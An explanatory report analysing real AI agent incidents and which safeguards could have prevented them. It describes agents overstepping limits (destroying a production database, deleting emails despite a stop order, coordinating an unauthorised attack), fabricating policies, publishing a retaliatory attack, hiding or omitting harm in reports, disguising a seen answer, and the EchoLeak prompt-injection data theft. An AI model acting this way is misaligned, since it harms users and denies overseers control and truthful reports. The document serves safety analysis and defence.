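Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine so the agent could compare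 the duplicates with the existing infrastructure.

The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting items individually. The command removes everything listed in the state file. It would have removed the duplicates if the agent had not replaced the file, but instead it removed the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with the automatic backups that Grigorev could see.

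The clean-up deleted the live system because the state file had been replaced. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the problem, but by itself it created only unwanted duplicates.

Human approval might not have helped here. Grigorev saw the agent's announcement, found it logical and let the command run. An approval prompt showing only `terraform destroy` would have given him no new information. He needed the list of what the command would remove, which Terraform can produce in advance. A check could generate that list and hold the command if anything on the list was also on a register of production resources. The check would have to run immediately before the command, because an approval from before the replacement would have applied to a different list.

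Grigorev could also have protected the database without any such comparison. AWS has a setting that prevents a database from being deleted, and he turned it on the next day. He notes that another command can switch it off, so an agent with full access could remove the protection first, but a single careless command could no longer delete the database.

A separate AWS account for the new website would have made the state file harmless, as long as the agent's credentials did not work in the old account. This was the simplest remedy, and it didn't require any software to inspect the state file. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

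AWS support found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and reviews each plan himself. This is safer, but he loses much of the convenience he wanted from the agent.

### Claude Cowork: whether the copies contain anything

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office tasks on a person's own computer. Wang and colleagues cite a bug report in which it reorganised a user's documents by copying them to a new place and deleting the originals. This is a common way to tidy folders, and each command was correct for that purpose. But the documents were in iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage, and their contents were not on the computer.

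iCloud can remove a file's contents from a Mac to free up space while keeping the original online. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Sonoma has changed iCloud Drive radically* (2023) describes the placeholder that traditionally stood in for such a file. In the Cowork case the placeholders were zero bytes long. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. iCloud keeps the computer and the online storage in step, so deleting a placeholder can delete the real document too.

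Comparing the copies with the originals would not have revealed the problem, because two empty files match. In the version that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the placeholders pass the user's check. A file listing could show sizes of zero, but some legitimate files are empty, and the agent or the check would have to distinguish them from placeholders.

An exact rule would forbid deleting a file until the operating system confirms that its contents are on the disk. The check would have to test every file, using the right method. Apple changed how macOS handles iCloud files in 2023, so a check designed to detect the old placeholders might have missed the new ones. Other storage services would need their own versions of the rule. Someone who knew iCloud well could have written such a rule in advance, but it is so specific that most people writing checks would probably have thought of it only after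 a loss.

The deletion was partly addressable, because a more general rule could have moved files to a trash folder instead of deleting them permanently. Writing that rule would not have required knowing about placeholders, and it would have given the user time to notice the loss. But people may not open an old document for months, and the trash may be emptied before then. The rule would also have to cover every command that can delete a file. A backup of the local disk would not have helped, since the files' contents were not stored there.

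A cloud service can sometimes recover files when a local check fails. In another Cowork case, described in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop. Nick Davidov, the investor who reported the deletion, later said that Apple's support staff had helped him recover the photos through an iCloud feature.

### The OpenClaw inbox: what the user said earlier

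Deleting the right emails can still be a failure if the user asked the agent to wait. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an assistant built on OpenClaw, the framework that Lobstar Wilde also used. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the assistant deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. Goldman (2026) writes that it deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database lists *Incident 1542* under a title that mentions only a reported attempt to delete emails.

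The assistant had worked well for weeks on a test inbox too small to trigger compaction, the condensing of a long session. In her post, which Willison quotes, Yue explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and that the assistant lost her instruction in the process.

Her explanation is plausible but not certain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the assistant's files, but had not worked out whether she had missed one.

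A command to delete an old newsletter doesn't show whether the user has agreed to the deletion. A check could store her messages outside the model, where compaction cannot remove them, and compare each proposed deletion with them. But it would then have to interpret ordinary language. If she later wrote "looks good, but keep the invoices", the check would have to determine whether that counted as permission, and for which emails. It would sometimes block a deletion she wanted or allow one she did not.

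Her approval could instead be a button press, which software can record without interpreting it. The assistant gets permission to read mail but not to delete it. It submits a list of suggested deletions, and separate software deletes those messages when she presses the button. This doesn't interfere with the task she set, because suggesting deletions requires only reading. It also passes the hindsight question easily, because she had stated the rule herself before anything went wrong. The deletion was addressable with this arrangement, but would have been only partly addressable with a check that had to infer her wishes from the chat.

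A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue telling the agent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03 pm. The agent kept issuing commands, so she had to run to the computer to stop it. A stop button that halted every tool call, whatever the model generated next, would not have needed a record of her earlier instruction. It could not have saved the first emails, but it would have reduced the loss.

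### Hugging Face: what the other agents are doing

In July 2026, many agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the board.

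Wang and colleagues report more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about 58 per agent, or roughly eight a day over the week the investigation covered. A limit on messages per agent could easily have allowed that many. A message asking for help is also harmless in most settings. A check that examined only one agent's posts could have passed each of them without detecting that hundreds of agents were working together.

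To recognise coordination, a check has to combine records from all the agents with information about which ones are supposed to work alone. A rule could then forbid those agents to write anywhere that another agent can read. Enforcing the rule would not require interpreting the messages, but someone would have to identify every shared place. A complete ban would have stopped the agents from helping one another, but each could still have acted alone. The coordination was therefore partly addressable, though this verdict doesn't cover the individual steps of the attack.

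Similarly, if a business runs 100 purchasing agents and limits each to $500 a day, together they can spend $50,000 a day without any of them breaking its limit. To limit the total, the business needs a shared counter that every agent checks and that reserves the money before each payment goes out. Without the reservation, two agents could check at the same moment, each find $500 left, and both spend it.

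### The price of knowing more

Whether a failure is visible in the action is therefore a matter of degree. A rule can also work with less information if it blocks more actions. For example, Railway could hold every volume deletion for approval without checking whether the volume is in staging or production. If a team deletes 200 staging volumes for every production volume, this rule requires 201 approvals, while a rule that checks the environment requires one.

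Each lookup requires a connection to another system, which someone has to update when that system changes. The check may also need access to sensitive records, which makes the check worth attacking. If the other system is unavailable, the check has to either let the action through or stop the agent's work, and a check shared by hundreds of agents can stop all of them.

Waiting for people is slower still and can leave work unfinished. When Wang and colleagues required a simulated user to confirm actions, GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in 7 of 27 sessions (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. This comparison is rough because the two groups cover different sets of incidents. However, they found that confirmation reduced task completion more than any other kind of defence they tested with that model.

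Owners can avoid some of these problems by limiting the agent's access so that a check needs fewer facts. For example, they can run Terraform in a separate cloud account or give the agent read-only access to an inbox. These limits work best when the task has a clear boundary, as Yue's did. They are harder to use when the agent's job is to change the live system, because the access it needs for the work also allows it to make the mistake.

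The verdicts below assume that the check has the knowledge in the middle column or the owner has made that knowledge unnecessary. A product that receives only the text of each call would catch fewer of these failures.

| Case | Knowledge needed beyond the command | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Which environment uses the volume | Addressable by Railway |
| Lobstar Wilde | The token's current price, or the wallet's balance | Addressable with a cap on transfers |
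| DataTalks.Club | What the state file lists at that moment, and which items are live | Addressable; a separate account removes the need to know |
| Claude Cowork | Whether each file's contents are on the disk | Partly addressable |
| OpenClaw inbox | Whether the user has approved the deletions | Addressable if software records the approval; partly if it must infer it from the chat |
| Hugging Face (coordination only) | What about 1,200 agents are doing together, and which should work alone | Partly addressable |

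## Failures in what the agent says, publishes or conceals

An agent can do harm by telling a customer something false, publishing an attack on someone, or leaving a deletion out of its final report. A check on actions may inspect every step and still allow it, because the operations themselves are ordinary.

### A login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, an AI support bot for the coding tool Cursor told users about a login policy that did not exist. The users had written to customer support because Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the bot's emailed reply, signed "Sam", called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

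Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, acknowledged the bot's "incorrect response" on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. According to *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, the episode reportedly led to cancelled subscriptions. None of these sources includes the number of cancellations, and some customers may have left because of the bug itself.

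The accounts also don't explain how the email was sent. If help-desk software mailed whatever text the model produced, the bot made no tool call and an action check would have had nothing to examine. If the bot called an email tool, a check would have found a reply sent to the right address about the problem the customer had raised. A rule could hold every such reply until a person approved it, but then the company would need staff to read everything its front-line bot wrote. An action check could therefore have addressed this failure only partly, at most.

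An output check fits the failure better, but it needs a record of the company's actual policies, kept outside the model, to compare statements against. A spending cap can limit payments regardless of what they are for, but no comparable rule separates true sentences from false ones. "You may use one device" and "You may use three devices" have the same form, and which one is true depends only on what the company has decided.

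Sam's claim was probably harder to check than the Replit agent's claim about rollback, because Replit's documentation contradicted its agent, while Cursor's documents may not have mentioned a device policy at all. A check that looks only for contradictions would miss an invented policy that the documents don't cover. A stricter check would match each statement about policy to a passage in the company's documents and hold the reply if it found none, but it would also block true answers missing from the documents.

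Even with complete documents, Sam could not have explained why customers were being logged out, because the company was still looking for the bug. But the check could have stopped the false explanation from reaching customers and passed their question to a person.

### When a person takes the last step

In 36 records of the Agent Incident Registry, a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of these records (86%) involve realized harm. Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 124 of the 380 records (33%) in which the agent itself acted.

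The registry includes many harmless demonstrations, which lower the share of harmful cases among agents that acted, while cases where someone relied on a wrong answer usually become public because they ended badly. The difference in shares therefore doesn't show that bad answers are more dangerous than bad actions.

In these 36 records, a person took the last step before the harm, so a check on the agent's calls could not have refused it. Another safeguard might have. For example, a bank can hold a customer's payment, whoever advised her to make it. Some of the 36 may not call for an output check either, because the label shows who acted but not whether the person relied on a false statement, faulty code or dangerous advice.

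Only six of the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI are fabrications, two of them by customer-facing agents. But Wang and colleagues include an incident only if the agent made a harmful tool call, which excludes bots that only answer questions. The number of false statements in a catalogue may depend more on its inclusion rules than on how often agents make false statements.

### Material that is harmful wherever it goes

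Suppose a user asks an AI agent for instructions for making a nerve agent, and the AI agent saves them in the user's own folder as `notes.txt`. The tool call writes a text file to a folder the AI agent is allowed to write to. The tool, folder and permission would be the same if the file held a shopping list, so finding the danger requires reading the text, which a content safeguard does. The safeguard doesn't need a company's records, because the instructions would be no less dangerous for being accurate or requested by the user.

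The Agent Incident Registry can't show how often this happens or whether content safeguards are working, since it excludes most text-only jailbreaks.

Content safeguards also make mistakes, partly because they have little information about what the material is for. When Wang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on their 108 rebuilt incidents, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of them. The tests ran offline on invented data and could not have harmed anyone, but the filter presumably reacted to material that would have been alarming in a real system.

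### METR's catalogue of overreach and deception

Some failures reflect how a model tends to behave more than any single message or call. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which METR judged that agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own capability tests of AI companies' models. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (its published reports on its models), three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

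METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. For the cases from its own tests, it quickly reviewed more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated and picked the ones it found most interesting. The catalogue is therefore a set of examples and can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

Each incident gets one score for overreach and one for deception, both defined by METR (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to users. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the behaviour. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the task's bounds. In higher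 tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard the same act would be for a human, and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably. An Anthropic model therefore helped grade a collection that mostly documents the conduct of Anthropic models, though it made only the finer distinctions.

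METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies applied it. But if an agent had erased the evidence, the incident would probably never have entered the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

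Catching an incident is also different from preventing it. Someone who reads the transcript the next day can discover that an agent cheated, but can't undo what it did. An action check can prevent some kinds of overreach. For example, an agent needs a connection to leave its sandbox over the network, and the sandbox can block that connection.

Deception often leaves much less evidence for an action check to detect. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to its task. It then widened its confidence interval, the stated range of uncertainty around its result, so that the result would not look "implausibly tight". A file permission might have kept the agent from seeing the answer. Once the agent had seen it, no rule about tool calls could have identified the interval as dishonest, and an output check would have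 had to repeat the agent's analysis. The best evidence came from an analysis of the model's internal activity, which found active features related to "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Features are patterns of activity that researchers associate with a concept, so they support the charge of deception without proving it.

### Stopping the act and leaving the disposition

A block can prevent an action without changing the tendency that produced it. Suppose an agent can't solve a test problem and tries to download the answer, but the sandbox blocks the connection. No harm follows, but the model still tends to cheat when it is stuck. On its next attempt, it might write code that passes only this test or falsely report success, and neither requires a forbidden call. Another company may also run the same model without the sandbox.

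When an agent overreaches and lies about it, a check on its actions may be able to address the overreach, but the disposition to lie calls for changing the model's training or inspecting its reasoning to detect when it appears.

Developers should keep records of refused calls, because they are useful evidence of how a model tends to behave. A company that counts only the harm that got through can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that repeatedly attempts harmful actions and is blocked each time. An occasional refused call may be a mistake, but repeated attempts to get around the same refusal are harder to explain that way.

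### Final messages that leave out the harm

Agents also give false accounts of their work without any sign of a plan to deceive. In the rebuilt incidents, the agent's final message left out or denied the harm in 57% of harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 37% of those with GPT-5.6-luna. These messages were not all lies. The figures combine omissions with denials, and some of the agents probably never recognised what they had done.

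Another result from Wang and colleagues supports the innocent explanation for at least some sessions. They had GPT-5.6-sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found no session in which the agent named the hazard in its own text before the harmful step, although in 64 the agent had already read a tool output that showed it. An agent that missed a hazard beforehand may also fail to notice the damage afterwards. But a model may recognise a hazard without writing it down, so we can't tell from the transcripts how many of the messages deliberately concealed something.

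Either way, the user believes that the job went well and doesn't look for the missing data while it is still recoverable. This sort of false report is easier to check than Sam's login policy, because the software around the agent can record which files it deleted, which rows it changed, and what it paid or sent. Wang and colleagues determined harm from such records and disregarded the agents' own accounts.

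A product could attach a list of these changes to the agent's final message. The user would read "1,206 rows deleted from the executives table" under the agent's note that the search function works again. The user could judge whether the deletion was a mistake, so the software would not have to. A long session may produce a list that nobody reads, so the changes that are hardest to undo should come first. The list would also miss any effect outside the systems that the product records.

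### Sending or words

Text and action are hardest to tell apart when an agent sends or publishes text. If the same text would have been fine sent to the right person through the right channel, the failure is in the sending, and an action check may be able to judge it from the recipient, the channel or the origin of the data. The failure is in the text itself if it would mislead or endanger the right person too.

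Email shows the difference well, because one tool can produce all of these failures:

| The email | Where the wrong lies | What a safeguard has to know | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate salary list goes to a stranger | Sending | Who may receive the list | Action check |
| A correct reply goes to the customer and to a hidden second recipient | Sending | Every address the mail server delivers to | Action check at the mail server |
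| A reply to the right customer cites an invented policy | Words | The company's real policies | Output check |
| Instructions for a weapon go to the person who asked for them | Words | What the material makes possible | Content safeguard |

In one of the rebuilt incidents, the agent sent email through a malicious server that secretly added a recipient. GPT-5.6-luna sent the email in all three sessions. A check that only compared the agent's call with a list of approved recipients could have passed the email, because the server added the extra address afterward. Anyone who claims to check outgoing email should therefore say whether the check inspects the agent's request or the message the server sends.

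### EchoLeak: a reply that sends data

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker steal private data through Copilot's replies to a user. The attacker first emailed the user. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with other material, and hidden instructions in the email made it put private data into the web address of an image in its reply. The program displaying the reply automatically requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker. Willison (2025) explains that in the older form of the attack, the data is in a link and is sent only when someone clicks it.

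Researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had released a fix by June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no known real-world attacks that used the flaw.

The user was entitled to see her own data, and nothing would have leaked if Copilot had displayed its reply as plain text. The data leaked when the display program fetched an image. A check limited to the model's tool calls would have missed that fetch, but a check on the display program's outgoing requests could have examined it. Kumar and colleagues also count such a fetch as an action by the agent.

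Such a check could enforce a rule that the display program never automatically loads anything from a web address that the model wrote. Someone could have proposed this rule in advance, since Willison says that attacks of this kind had already turned up in a dozen products. Users would no longer see some images in the replies they receive, which seems a small loss for an office assistant.

Microsoft's existing defences were narrower. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack evaded a filter for injected instructions, got around the removal of suspicious links, and abused a list of approved sites. The list failed because it restricted only where the first request could go, and a Microsoft service on it fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf. Microsoft could have addressed this leak with a ban on automatic loading, which restricts leaks that need no click. Data could still leak through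 a link that the user clicks.

A system has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, takes in text from attackers, and can send data out. The ban removes the third condition. Ravia (2025) warns in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the same technique may work on other chatbots and agents that retrieve documents, so their makers have reason to adopt a similar rule before an attack.

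### A published attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw and used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

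Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had written up this task so beginners could learn from it. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had a link to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's account of their statement, the operator had told the agent to blog frequently so that they could read what it was doing instead of getting messages. When it reported comments on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down",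 though it also included an instruction not to be an asshole.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He is the injured party, but he gives evidence for his estimates, including his finding that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, at regular intervals day and night. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still has "allegedly" in its title.

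A check could detect the call that published the post, but a friendly post about the rejected proposal would have needed the same call. On a blog where the agent was free to publish, the fault was therefore in what the post said. Publication mattered too, because only the operator would have read the attack if the blog had been private.

This failure was partly addressable. A private blog would also have served the operator's stated purpose, so a rule could have limited the agent to posting there and required approval for anything public. The operator could have written this rule without foreseeing a quarrel with a maintainer. However, the agent had to comment publicly on GitHub to contribute code, and it could have made the same accusations there. An operator who tells an agent not to ask is also likely to approve posts without reading them, and one who wanted the attack would have approved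 it.

Each of the other safeguards addresses part of the remaining problem. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked through their websites, so a content safeguard might have stopped it. But a filter strict enough to block every attack would also block fair criticism of a named person. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw all of the agent's activity. An output check could have compared the post with the public discussion, and Shambaugh says the post contained obvious factual errors, but the check could not have verified claims about his motives. Training a model not to retaliate when someone rejects its work would address the behaviour most directly, but an operator can still write a personality file that encourages retaliation.

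Ars Technica then published an article about the case that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Journalists published the article, so checks on an agent's calls weren't relevant, but searching his blog for the quotations would have shown that they weren't there. Ars Technica admitted the fabrication and withdrew the article.

### Merged code with a flaw

In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, an agent merges its changes into a project's main version even though a required check, an automatic test that the project's rules say must pass first, is failing. Merging is wrong here whatever the quality of the code. The hosting service has the test result and can refuse the merge until the test passes, so an action check can address this failure.

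When code passes every test but still contains a flaw, the merge looks like any other. An action check can enforce that the tests ran and that a second person approved the change, but it can't establish that the tests cover the right cases or that the reviewer noticed the error. Finding the flaw takes better tests and careful review, which compare the code with what it is supposed to do, much as an output check compares an answer with a reference.

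For example, the maintainers later discussed the proposal that Shambaugh closed and decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth adding. They concluded this by thinking about the code, and no property of the merge request would have revealed it.

### If everything an agent does is an action

A vendor might object that this boundary is artificial, because even a chat reply appears only when a program displays it, and that program could withhold it. Sam's answer went out as an email, the attack on Shambaugh was a change to a website, and EchoLeak turned a reply into a network request. On this view, everything an agent does is an action, and a sufficiently thorough action check would cover all of it.

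The objection is right that software can intercept a reply just as it can intercept a payment, and a company may sensibly run all of its checks at the same point. But to stop Sam's email and let the correct replies through, the software would still have needed the company's policies and a way to compare the email with them. That comparison is an output check, even if the vendor sells it as part of an action check.

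The broader definition also groups together failures that differ in what people can still do afterwards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues contrast the journalist to whom the Bing chatbot declared its love, who could close the window, with the founder who learned of the Replit deletion only after it was complete. When an agent only says something false, the listener may still have a chance to doubt it before acting. This is weak protection, since Cursor's customers had little reason to doubt an email from support. Still, a correction can sometimes reach the listener in time, but it can't restore a deleted database.

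A vendor can define "action" as broadly as it likes, as long as it applies the same test to every failure it claims its product can catch. For a false statement, the vendor has to name the source the statement would have been checked against and show that the source existed before the agent answered. For a personal attack, it has to state a rule that would have blocked the post about Shambaugh without blocking ordinary criticism. If the vendor can do neither, its product could have delayed the message but had no basis for blocking it.

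## What rebuilt incidents show about checks on actions

A claim that an action check would have stopped an incident can rest on three kinds of evidence. Someone can read the published account and judge whether the check would have worked. Software can test the recorded command against the check's rules. Researchers can also rebuild the situation offline and have a model choose its action again, with and without the check.

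### Judging from the published account

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues for surrounding agents with several layers of checks. Part of its evidence is a survey of 52 public incidents, from the launch of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in March 2016 to January 2026. The researchers judged whether layered checks would have fully prevented each incident, partly mitigated it or failed to address it.

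Judging a check from an incident's description takes little effort, and it works for incidents that nobody can rebuild. It may also be enough, without an experiment, when the rule is narrow and the event is well described. For example, a wallet that enforces a $1,000 cap would stop a $40,000 transfer. In less simple cases, the coders have to imagine what information the check would have had and what the agent would have done after a refusal. An agent that can't delete a storage volume may ask for help, or it may look for another way, as the agent at PocketOS did when it searched for a token after its login credentials failed to match.

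A high score for several layers of checks together also isn't evidence that action checks alone are effective, because it doesn't show which layer was responsible. According to the same paper, comparing an agent's claim of success with the evidence can stop people from accepting a false claim, but preventing a destructive action requires a permission, a sandbox or an approval beforehand.

### Replaying the recorded command

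Squidbrake published *12 real AI agent incidents, replayed* (2026) on its own website. According to Wang and colleagues, it tests the commands reported in 12 incidents against Squidbrake's own rules. No model makes a decision during the replay, and there is no comparison run. Wang and colleagues mention no outside evaluator and do not report in their summary how many of the incidents the rules blocked.

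Even a score of 12 out of 12 would prove little. A check that blocks only those 12 exact commands would get that score, and so would one that blocks everything, because the test includes no ordinary work. A replay does show whether a rule matches a command as written, which is useful because people make mistakes when they write rules, but it can't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked.

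A company can learn more by replaying its own logs. The documentation of ai-tool-guard, a programming library for checking tool calls, explains how to run a recorded production trace through a new policy and list the calls it would have blocked. Most calls in such a trace are presumably ordinary work, so the list helps estimate false alarms. In the documentation's example, each recorded call consists of the tool's name, its arguments and some attributes of the user. A company could use such a record to test a rule about a storage volume's environment only if it had logged the environment too.

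A sequence of commands can also be dangerous when each command looks ordinary. Karakun's *coding agent pushed deletion to main* (2026) describes an agent that imported a module, reverted an earlier change, committed the result and pushed it to the shared code. Together, these ordinary-looking commands emptied two repositories and started a production deployment. Neither the model nor a safety classifier stopped the agent. A replay that judged each command by its text would probably have passed all four. To catch this, a check would have had to examine the combined changes before the push, for instance by holding any push that removes most of a repository's files.

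*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software for replaying whole agent runs. The software records the inputs and outputs of each model call, tool call and routing decision, so a developer can replay some steps from the record and run new code at the others. In one example, an agent asked to make a trade worth about $1,000 sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay passes the model's recorded mistake to a trading tool that now caps the value of an order, and the cap blocks the sale.

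Chawla and Koul did this for six incidents, including a refund of the wrong size and an email to too many people. Every test failed when the tool had no guard and passed when it had one. They also made 192 versions of the guarded tools with small deliberate faults, and the tests caught every version that let the recorded action through. A team can use such tests to find out whether a later code change has broken a check. The six incidents are much weaker evidence about real failures, because Chawla and Koul derived them from known failure modes, simulated the model, and wrote the incidents, guards and tests together. They say the results validate only the mechanism.

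### Rebuilding the incident so that a model decides again

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim about cause and effect, and test the claim by experiment. AI agents do most of the building in ROGUE-AI, and the method has six steps:

1. **State the claim.** An agent with task T, in an environment that contains hazard H, takes an action that causes harm h. In the Replit case, the task is to fix a broken search, the hazard is a test suite that uses the production database, and the harm is the loss of production records.
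2. **Build two versions.** One contains the hazard. The other, for the comparison run, keeps the task and whatever makes the action attractive but removes the hazard. In the Replit rebuild, the tests in the second version use a temporary database.
3. **Check the build.** A scripted reckless agent must cause harm in the first version and never in the second, and a careful one must cause none. A model from a different vendor than the builder's reviews whether ordinary work leads to the hazard. Where the report omits a detail, the builder uses a neutral default and may not add a rule, pressure or a hint.
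4. **Run current models.** Each of five models normally gets three sessions in each version.
5. **Let code decide whether harm occurred.** The code inspects the files, database rows, payments and sent mail at the end of the session, and ignores the agent's own account.
6. **Compare the rates.** The effect of the hazard on a given model is

τ = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(not H))

"Do" means that the researchers set the hazard themselves instead of just observing it. If τ is above zero, the suspected cause produces the harm in that model. Wang and colleagues call a rebuild "supported" if the difference between the two versions is statistically significant after correcting for the number of rebuilds tested. They call it "suggestive" if the hazard version caused harm but the difference did not meet that standard.

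In the Replit rebuild, the project's README file states that preview, test and production share one database. The models erased the production records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 comparison sessions. The rate varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6-luna never erased the records, even in 60 repeated sessions.

A comparison run can also test a remedy. In the Replit case, giving the tests their own database is close to what Replit did after the incident, so the result supports that remedy. It is not evidence that a check would work if it left the database shared and tried to recognise the dangerous command.

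### How often the harm came back

The team made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of comparison sessions without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it. The higher rates cover only sessions where the agent faced the hazard, so they don't estimate how often agents fail in daily use.

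Current models repeated the harm in about half of the 108 rebuilds during the main test. Of the 108, 32 were supported and 23 were suggestive. In two more, models caused harm but no comparison was run. In the other 51, none of the five models caused any harm. The researchers report reproducing 89% of the rebuilds, but that figure includes later attempts on those 51. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of them without any change to the rebuild. The harm occurred in another 16 after changes such as allowing more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out.

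Nobody reproduced the remaining 12 incidents. Seven involve destructive commands or cloud operations, and their reports include little about the session before the harmful command. Three would have required an agent to leave its test environment when nothing in the task gave it a reason to. The last two are EchoLeak and a data leak through a GitHub tool, and in both, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the planted requests attacks and refused them. Failing to reproduce these incidents doesn't disprove the reports, since the missing conversation may have affected the outcome.

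Differences between individual rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 18% for root causes and 2% for models. This supports judging each incident by its details rather than by its root cause.

A single rebuild is less reliable than the totals. Another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original rebuilds. The two sets had similar harm rates, 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but they agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. In seven of the 108 rebuilds, the comparison version may have differed in more than the hazard, so those other differences may explain part of the measured effect.

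All the rebuilds are simulations with invented data, and nearly all the sessions used one simple agent program. To test realism, the researchers also ran ten rebuilds of destructive actions in two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. In the iCloud rebuild, both products deleted the documents in every session. Neither caused harm in the other nine, and in the Replit rebuild both stopped to ask for permission. The same two models behaved almost identically in the simple program.

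Newer models may also cause harm less often. On 63 of the rebuilds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models.

### Harm with a safeguard in place

For 62 rebuilds, the researchers also tested safeguards taken from each incident's report or the vendor's fix. The table gives the number of sessions with harm out of all finished sessions.

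| Model | Instructions or labels for the model | Tool-layer checks | Approval by a simulated user | Data-flow tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0/39 | 3/144 | 0/27 | 0/27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3/42 | 6/154 | 0/27 | 0/33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2/39 | 7/144 | 0/27 | 0/27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11/39 | 5/144 | 0/27 | 0/27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10/39 | 5/144 | 0/27 | 0/27 |

Tool-layer checks include allowlists, deny-lists, scoped credentials and spending caps. The column for instructions and labels covers rules in the system prompt and markings on untrusted text. It also includes a language model that monitors actions, so it doesn't test written instructions and labels alone.

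Across all four kinds, the models caused harm in 1% to 7% of sessions, compared with 18% to 33% without a safeguard. Subtracting one range from the other wouldn't give the safeguards' effect, because the ranges come from different sets of rebuilds. The 18% to 33% covers all 108, including the 51 in which no model caused harm, while the 1% to 7% covers only the 62 with safeguards. Safeguards probably did prevent much of the harm, but the published totals don't include a rate without safeguards for those 62, so they can't be used to calculate how much.

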